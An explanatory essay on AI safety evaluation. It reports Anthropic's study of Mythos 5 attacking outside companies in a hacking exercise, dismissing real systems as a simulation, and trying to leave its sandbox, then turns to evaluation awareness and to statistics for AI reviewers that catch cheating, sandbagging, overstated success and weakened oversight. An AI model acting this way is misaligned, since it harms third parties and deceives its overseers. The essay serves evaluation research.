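Anthropic audits its models' conduct before release, and its report on Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

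Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks did slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. A small difference in an average can be noise, but it can also come from a large difference in a few situations that the test barely covers.

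Until late August, the company also had little chance of catching the incidents by reviewing transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that for most evaluations, the company had run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. A review of a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

Even after Anthropic found the transcripts, it misread them at first. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September after rerunning parts of the transcripts with changes.

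In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence from the PyPI run on its own and concluded that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. In another experiment, the researchers replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, about the same share as before. It abandoned its original route to publishing only when told outright in a message that the system was live on the public internet.

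Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The researchers don't claim to know what the model believed. Its answers contradicted each other and depended on how the question was worded.

A reassuring transcript also turned out to be misleading. In July the company was somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop, because it was the newest of the three models then involved. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of replays, so its original decision was atypical.

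### From one event to a rate

Anthropic built a simulation of the PyPI incident to measure how often Mythos 5 would act that way, since a single incident can't show this. In the simulation, the only solution to the exercise lay outside the permitted targets. An AI auditor simulated the environment, and a grader checked each run for severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

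If each model had 150 runs, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 extends about six points either way, so its lead over the other two is far too large for chance. The two-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 means nothing. The company also tested whether models would try to get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during ordinary programming jobs that they couldn't finish inside it:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
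|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The company describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in both tests, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 did about as badly as Opus 5 in the hacking exercise but much better in the sandbox test. Averaging the two tests into a single "harmful action rate" would hide that difference.

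The 82% is the rate of any severely harmful action, not only of repeating the PyPI attack. The auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the figure. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it correctly treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people or companies it met as bots or actors.

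Still, the rerun shows that the PyPI incident wasn't a one-off. It also shows that Opus 4.8 did less than half as badly as Mythos 5 in this exercise, though the pre-release report had judged the two roughly comparable.

### How 82% fits with a low average

A model's overall rate of harm is an average over situations. If a dangerous situation makes up a share s of all sessions, and the model does harm in a share h of those sessions and a share r of the others, then

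overall rate = s × h + (1 − s) × r.

Suppose the dangerous situation arises once in a million sessions, and Mythos 5 does harm in 82% of the sessions where it arises and in no others. Its overall rate of harm is then 0.82 per million sessions. A developer who tested 5,000 sessions drawn at random would have about a 0.5% chance of including one with the dangerous situation, and so would almost certainly find no harm. But over ten million sessions, the developer should expect about eight harmful ones.

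Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would reduce the eight harmful sessions to about three. But if people began giving models ten times as many impossible tasks, the number would rise to 33, even though the newer model behaves better on each task. A developer therefore has to watch s as well as h. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its exercise arise in real use.

The company's training records show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes (one in 4,000), the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was only a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer screen, some of which had no working solution. Early in training, the rate on some of these tasks was 0.65%, 26 times the overall rate. Someone who saw only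 the overall rate would have had little reason to look at those tasks. The behaviour was milder than in the PyPI run, so these rates aren't comparable with the 82%.

Anthropic argues that similar attacks are unlikely in ordinary use because nobody has told Claude to hack anything and additional safeguards are running. The first reason is reasonable for the PyPI attack but weaker for recklessness in general. The sandbox test used ordinary programming work, and Mythos 5 still tried to escape in more than half of its runs.

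Rebuilding a known incident also gives little evidence about situations that nobody has thought of yet. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A test built around hacking exercises would not have included this situation.

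### Do behavioural tests give stable results?

Developers could avoid some of this work if a model behaved consistently enough for one test to predict its behaviour elsewhere. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) looked for this consistency in models' attitudes to gambling. Their tests don't measure harmful conduct, but they show how far a disposition measured in one situation carries over to another.

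In the basic test, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens. The researchers varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and offered each choice 50 times. The sure amount at which the model switches from the gamble is its certainty equivalent. A model that maximizes its average winnings switches at about 10, and a cautious model switches lower.

The researchers then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the order of the options and the format of the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it was shown all the sure amounts together or one at a time. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four by the paper's measure, in which higher figures mean more variation, although the paper's text calls it the most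 stable.

Changes that might reasonably matter had more effect. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10% to 24%. Opus 5 switched at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a person. In six of 13 realistic scenarios it was strongly cautious, and in most of the rest it was close to neutral.

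GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost identical answers to many versions of one question, but its behavior changed when the stakes grew. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are consistent because they calculate the average outcome, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. If so, the models may be less consistent in real work, where instructions rarely state the odds. The researchers also warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

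Repeating and rewording the same scenarios in a safety test can therefore show that a low rate is reproducible without showing that it applies to other scenarios. Higher stakes made these models more cautious, which would be good for safety if it held generally, but the PyPI run had high stakes for outsiders and Mythos 5 explained them away.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

A model may recognise or suspect that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, a low rate of harm in testing may not carry over to real use.

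Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asking whether each came from an evaluation or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test. Suppose it recognises 98.9% of 1,000 runs as tests, and none of the 1,000 shows a failure. Only the 11 unrecognised runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use. With no failures in 11 runs, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 24%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 runs would normally give.

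That calculation probably exaggerates the problem for current models. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working on a task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to an earlier study of evaluation awareness. It points out that an image classifier can distinguish indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to tell whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

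Williams and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, unprompted, that its alignment was being tested. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. If only those runs were uninformative, at least 732 of the 1,000 clean runs would still count, and the upper bound would be about 0.4%. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so the share of clean runs to discount is unknown but lies somewhere between the shares used in the two calculations.

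Replayed conversations come closer to real use, within a factor of 2.6 on all three of the study's measures of awareness. Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the files and services it relied on have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate them. When that model had access to the original files, records of earlier tool use and other help, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real run 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Without that help, the judge picked the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

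Awareness of being tested can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the models did severe harm only when they had described the situation as fake, so recognising the simulation seems to have raised the rate. Evaluators can't correct for awareness just by raising a low rate, because the direction of the error depends on how the model acts on its suspicion. A model that misbehaves in simulations could still be safe in real use if it always knew the difference, but in the PyPI run Mythos 5 insisted that the real internet was a simulation.

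### Are the incidents just anecdotes?

A sceptic could reply that most of the alarm about AI conduct comes from a few striking transcripts. Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, made that case about research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend). They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

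A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Researchers took this as a sign that she could combine words to make new meanings, but they hadn't worked out how often she would produce a fitting pair by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realising it. In Nim's best-known long sentence, he used 16 signs to plead repeatedly for an orange.

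Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming has similar weaknesses: it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theories and exaggerates its results. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind, although a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. Another is a study that told a model to complete a task at all costs, then told it to shut down. Nobody would have called the model dangerous if it had wavered in the same way between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

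Defenders of the research accept much of this for claims about how often models misbehave, since a tester can produce almost any rate by choosing the instructions. They reply that one real case can still refute a claim that a model always follows its rules, or prove that it is capable of something. They also defend the language, arguing that nobody can define deception without referring to what the deceiver believes. They add that even if a model is only playing a character, the character's conduct matters because users encounter it.

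Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the argument from worst cases. They compare a single incident to a tennis player's wrong call that an opponent's serve was out. The call may have been cheating or an honest mistake, and only a pattern over many points can show which. They also reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the possible harm is so great. They are right about what to believe, but people can act on a small probability without believing the event is likely. A 5% chance that a model will attack outsiders is a good reason to disconnect its test environment from the internet.

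The incidents of 2026 support both sides. The PyPI run is harder to dismiss as contrived than the TaskRabbit story, because nobody designed it to make Mythos 5 attack outsiders and it harmed real companies. That objection still has some force, because the model was in an exercise in which it was instructed to break into a computer and given false information about the internet.

At the same time, the company first misread the transcripts in the way Summerfield and colleagues had warned about, by taking the models' written statements as evidence of what they believed. The mistake made the models look more innocent, whereas the critics had mainly worried about researchers making models look more sinister. The company corrected it by using the methods the critics had asked for, including repeated runs, comparisons with altered versions, and testing several models on the same scenario.

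*Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that experiments on scheming often differ greatly from real use, and proposes monitoring real incidents as well. This would avoid invented scenarios and might catch behaviour that no tester had imagined. But a collection of incidents, like a collection of social media posts, can't give a rate, because it doesn't count the times nothing went wrong. Researchers would still have to recreate the situations to find out how often a model misbehaves in them, and study ordinary use to find out how often those situations arise.

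## Can transcripts be read at scale without creating another unreliable score?

Measuring how often a model misbehaves or a grader is wrong takes more reading than people have time for. People could check the faulty tasks in *τ-bench* and CORE-Bench by hand, but Anthropic's search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. Evaluators therefore leave most of the reading to AI reviewers, language models that label transcripts for a particular behaviour, such as refusing the task. Counting the labels gives a new aggregate result, and the AI reviewer is a new grader whose mistakes can distort it.

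### What the pass rates had hidden

In its case study *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether the scores from its hacking exercise reflected what the models could do. It began with the exercise's transcripts, which were few enough to examine in several ways. Each model had attempted every puzzle ten times, and the newest models from the two developers had each solved 55% of the puzzles at least once.

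The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten puzzles. Some models refused outright. Others tried for a while, then declared the puzzle impossible or asked the user for help.

They then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts. No transcript was short enough to suggest that a model had guessed the answer or that the grader was broken. But about 30% of the attempts by one model, code-named B4, ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in those attempts were apologies for not complying. B4 usually sent the apologies through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. They also found that two models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although it had been set to "high".

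The third approach was to search for particular behaviours with keywords and with GPT-4.1, a language model that read messages one at a time. The keyword search found a standard refusal in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a policy warning in 31% of B5's. (The AI Security Institute's shorter summary leaves out B4's 30% and attributes B5's two figures to different agents.) GPT-4.1 found that, on ten unsolved puzzles, three other models spent 20% to 60% of their messages calling the puzzle unsolvable, asking for more information or telling the user what to do.

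B4's refusals counted as failures. Excluding them wouldn't measure its true ability either, because it may have refused hard puzzles more often than easy ones. AISI concluded that B4 might have scored much higher if it hadn't refused, but couldn't tell by how much.

The evidence about B4 is strong because the reading, the message counts and the keywords all agree. The figures for giving up are less certain because the researchers only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels and didn't measure its error rate.

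### From a suspicion to a label

Successes that came from cheating are rarer and harder to recognise than refusals. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system for finding them in which three language models review each transcript. Each reviewer gets the original score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and includes an "other" category for anything new. For each suspected case, the reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.

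CAISI kept a case if its average confidence rating was at least 5. A case rated 8, 6 and 2 (average 5.3) would stay, but one rated 9, 3 and 2 (average 4.7) would be dropped even though one reviewer was almost certain.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the team built its rubrics by starting with deliberately overzealous reviewers, which might flag every internet search, for example. People then read the flagged transcripts, narrowed the rubric and saved their own labels for later tests. Where the reviewers disagreed, the team looked for an unclear rule. Reviewers had often mistaken a legitimate solution for a shortcut, but did so much less once they could see the intended solution.

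Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, turned lessons from CAISI, AISI, METR and others into a general procedure. Their running example is a reviewer that detects refusals on Cybench:

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether it could trust its Cybench results.
2. Build a database of transcripts. This includes removing incomplete runs and checking that every model has the same number of attempts.
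3. Explore the transcripts. Scores were unexpectedly low, and reading showed agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway.
4. Refine the question into something observable, in this case how often agents refuse.
5. Develop the reviewer. A keyword search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the team wrote a rubric with four grades, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the reviewing model sometimes carried on with the hacking puzzle instead of judging the transcript.
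6. Validate the reviewer against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun the attempts in which an agent refused.

The reviewer chose the correct grade out of four for 99.0% of 400 transcripts. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of actual refusals that the reviewer catches, and a perfect score is 1.

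Those figures probably overstate the reviewer's accuracy somewhat. A researcher on the project supplied the human labels, and the team rewrote its definition of indirect refusal after seeing the reviewer's mistakes, then tested the new version on the same transcripts. Refusal is also relatively easy to recognise. The result shows that an AI reviewer can identify a well-defined behaviour very accurately, but not that it will detect cheating or deception as well.

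### What a finding has to prove

How accurate a reviewer needs to be depends on the claim. The first of four principles from Kirgis and colleagues is to decide whether an analysis is about capability, usefulness or safety, because that determines how strong the evidence must be.

A few confirmed incidents are enough to warn that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. People can check each transcript the reviewer flags, so a false alarm only wastes some reading time, and the main risk is that the reviewer misses cases. But if an evaluator claims that the agent deletes databases in 1% of runs, both false alarms and missed cases will distort the figure, so the evaluator needs to have measured the reviewer's error rates.

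The second principle is to make sure the transcripts contain what the reviewer needs. A reviewer that can't see the agent's instructions can't tell whether the agent broke them. CAISI found that its reviewers struggled even to tell whether a run had succeeded until CAISI gave them the score.

The third principle is to have people check the labels on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric. This would have made Dubois and colleagues' test stricter.

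The fourth is to relate the labels to the results, starting with how common the behaviour is among passes and among failures. Suppose agents that complain of a missing file pass 10% of their runs, and other agents pass 50%. The ratio of 0.2 doesn't prove that the missing file caused the failures, since difficult tasks may need more files. The evaluator would have to restore the file and rerun the tasks to find out.

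### Why most flags can be wrong

An accurate reviewer can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain cheating, and a reviewer catches 95% of the real cases but also flags 2% of the clean runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No cheating | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags (32%) are correct. Reporting the share of flagged runs as the cheating rate would give 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

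When the behaviour being looked for is rare, most of a reviewer's flags may be false alarms. METR (2025) tested reviewers on the hand-labelled part of MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the runs that contained cheating or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). If 1% of runs contained the behaviour and a reviewer caught 85% of them at the same false-alarm rate, only about one flag in seven would be correct.

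Adding reviewers can help. If two reviewers each had the error rates in the table and made their mistakes independently, they would both flag the same 90 or so real cases and four false ones, so 96% of their joint flags would be right. If they always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. The benefit is probably somewhere in between, because language models often learn from similar data and a shared rubric can cause the same errors in all of them.

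### Recovering the true rate

An evaluator who knows the reviewer's error rates can work backwards from the flags. If p is the share of runs with a flag, s is the share of real cases that the reviewer catches (its sensitivity) and f is the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake, then

true rate = (p − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02) = 0.0093/0.93, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. It rearranges the earlier formula for marking errors to solve for the true score.

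The correction is sensitive to errors in f, the false-alarm rate, which the evaluator has to estimate. If the real rate is 2% but the evaluator estimates 1%, the corrected cheating rate is 2.1%. If the evaluator estimates 3%, the corrected rate is −0.1%, which is impossible.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If r is the corrected rate, n is the number of runs, and people have labelled m₀ clean runs and m₁ real cases to measure the reviewer's errors, then

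variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1.1 points with 200 clean runs and 100 real cases, so the estimate of 1% is almost worthless. With 5,000 clean runs, it falls to 0.28 points. Labelling more real cases would hardly help, because r² is tiny when the behaviour is rare. For estimating a low rate, labelling ordinary runs is therefore far more useful than collecting striking examples of cheating to test the reviewer on.

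Published attempts have run into these limits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. One estimate of the judge's errors depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others (3.2%). The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, because false matches alone could account for that many.

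The correction also fails when a reviewer misses too many errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that handle customer transactions and found that an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover an error rate from zero flags. Where such a judge flags one reply in ten, the paper estimates that the true error rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

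Even a well-measured error rate for a judge may not apply to a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each. Omni-Judge's marking errors hurt some models more than others, which is a reason to check that assumption.

For rare behaviour, it is often better to have people read the flagged runs. At ten minutes each, the 293 flagged runs would take about 49 hours, compared with more than 1,600 hours for all 10,000. The readers would confirm 95 cases, a rate of at least 0.95%. To estimate how many cases the reviewer missed, they would also have to read some unflagged runs, as Dubois and colleagues advise. If they read 300 and found nothing, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the 9,707 unflagged runs could still be missed cases. That would be 97 more cases,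 for a true rate as high as 1.9%.

### Random samples and targeted searches

Someone looking for examples of cheating should choose different transcripts from someone estimating how often it happens. Suppose 40 of the 100 cheating runs are among 200 runs that passed in suspiciously few steps. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading such runs, because a quick pass may mean that the agent found a shortcut. Someone who reads all 200 will find 40 cases, which are very useful for repairing the benchmark, but the 20% cheating rate applies only to these quick passes.

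Someone who reads 200 randomly chosen runs should expect to find about two cases. Finding two would give an estimated rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 3.6%. That estimate is imprecise, but it applies to the whole set of runs.

Adding the two results would give 42 cases in 400 transcripts, or 10.5%, which isn't the rate for any group of runs. Evaluators should report the search and the random sample separately. They can combine groups only by weighting each one by its size. For example, if a random 200 of the other 9,800 runs contained one case, the estimate for those runs would be 49 cases. Adding the 40 from the quick passes gives 89 in 10,000, or about 0.9%.

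Transcripts collected to show a behaviour can greatly overstate how common it is. In METR's collection, 1,676 of the 2,690 runs that people reviewed (62%) showed one of the behaviours of interest. METR had told models to misbehave in most of those runs and found the rest through keywords, odd scores and similar clues. It warns against treating the frequency of the labels as a base rate.

Random reading, by contrast, often misses rare behaviour. NIST lists four runs in which a model solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the answer online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. That was about 0.3% of runs, so a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 26% chance of including at least one. CAISI's reviewers read every transcript instead.

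*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, applies the same approach to 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce's own work. An AI reviewer found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe cases of agents weakening oversight without permission in 1.9%.

Sampling error accounts for only about 0.4 points either way. A false-alarm rate of 1% would matter more, because about half of the flagged sessions would then be mistakes. But the same reviewer flagged severe weakening of oversight in at most one of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own work, so its false-alarm rate is probably far below 1%, at least for sessions like those.

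While refining the rubric, Transluce also had a second model argue against every severe flag. This check removes false alarms but can't find missed cases, so it can only lower the rate, just as rereading only the failures can only raise a benchmark score. Transluce warns against using its figures to rank models, since each model appeared in a different, non-random part of the data.

### Who checks the reviewer?

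Reviewers that check graders for mistakes can make mistakes too, so they seem to need reviewers of their own. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reviewer. The refusal results support this argument, but the judge that caught a fifth of the error patterns shows that it doesn't hold for every behaviour.

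In practice, the chain of checks ends with human labels, which are only as reliable as the process used to produce them. In the study of product recommendations, the labelling form showed people the AI judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges would have biased their labels towards it. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the reviewer's output from the people who check it.

Evaluators can also use an imperfect reviewer if they know what its errors affect. The recommendation judge made 24 mistakes against the human labels, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. These mostly cancelled out in the measured rate, which was off by only four points, but any single label could still be wrong.

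A common substitute for human labels is to run the AI reviewer several times and check whether its labels agree. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transect*, which demonstrates an AISI tool of the same name released in October 2026. The tool puts an AI reviewer's labels on the same timeline as recorded facts, such as the number of tokens the model used, and links each label to the passage it is based on.

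The demonstration covered a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a machine-learning paper. The agent and its 79 helper agents produced about 13 million tokens. Opus 4.7 also served as the reviewer, labelling the research activity in each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs.

Pilditch and colleagues stress that such agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. A reviewer that misunderstands a category can misapply it five times in a row, just as Sol chose the same bedroom in all 12 responses. A model that reviews its own work may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

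The reviewer labelled only two of the 580 outputs "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the reviewer may have missed them because it could give each output only one main label. Looking up the references gave firmer evidence about the paper's quality. Of the agent's 46 references, 18 had no match in three public databases, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. A missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but a person can check each one.

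Pilditch and colleagues also warn about the number of choices an analyst makes, including the reviewing model, the rubric and whether to label messages or whole runs. If four reasonable rubrics give rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%, an analyst who publishes only one can pick the rate that best suits their argument. Transect stores the prompts, settings and responses behind each label so that others can check them. Similarly, Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a tool that lets people inspect each step a coding agent took to analyse a set of transcripts. Neither tool prevents an analyst from trying several rubrics and reporting one, but an evaluator can fix the rubric in advance or publish the results from every rubric tried.

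### Is the reading worth the cost?

AISI paid about £300 to check 90 failed attempts for ten different statements, or about 33p per statement per transcript. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would cost about £2,130. The 90 attempts had all run to the token limit, so the average transcript would probably cost less to check. The human labels would cost extra, and for a rare behaviour they may cost more than the checking itself.

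An evaluator with a fixed budget could spend the money on more runs instead of on reading transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators usually learn more from reading a few transcripts closely, but that depends on why the score is uncertain. More runs will help if the problem is that there were only 20. AISI would have learned little from another ten attempts by B4 at every puzzle, because most would have produced more apologies.

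### What the written reasoning can show

Many transcripts include reasoning that the model wrote before acting, but this may not reflect what produced the action. METR found that the reasoning made little difference to detecting cheating, which is usually visible in the agent's code. But the reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one.

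That second result partly reflects how METR made its examples. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, and the model often wrote openly about its plan. METR had another model remove any mention of the instruction, but the plan remained. A model that underperformed without writing down a plan could leave no evidence for a reviewer to find, and METR thinks some sandbagging is probably undetectable from transcripts.

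Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by choosing behaviours they can check against recorded events. Transluce's rubric for overstated success compares what the agent told the user with the results it had received, and doesn't require an intention to lie. In one session, an agent used a faulty tool to ask the user 16 questions, and every reply came back empty. It still recorded specific decisions as the user's own and saved them for later agents to follow. The empty replies prove that the record was false, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

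Explaining why an agent acted as it did takes an experiment, such as Anthropic's replays of the PyPI run with altered evidence. Reading the original transcript more carefully could not have replaced these experiments.
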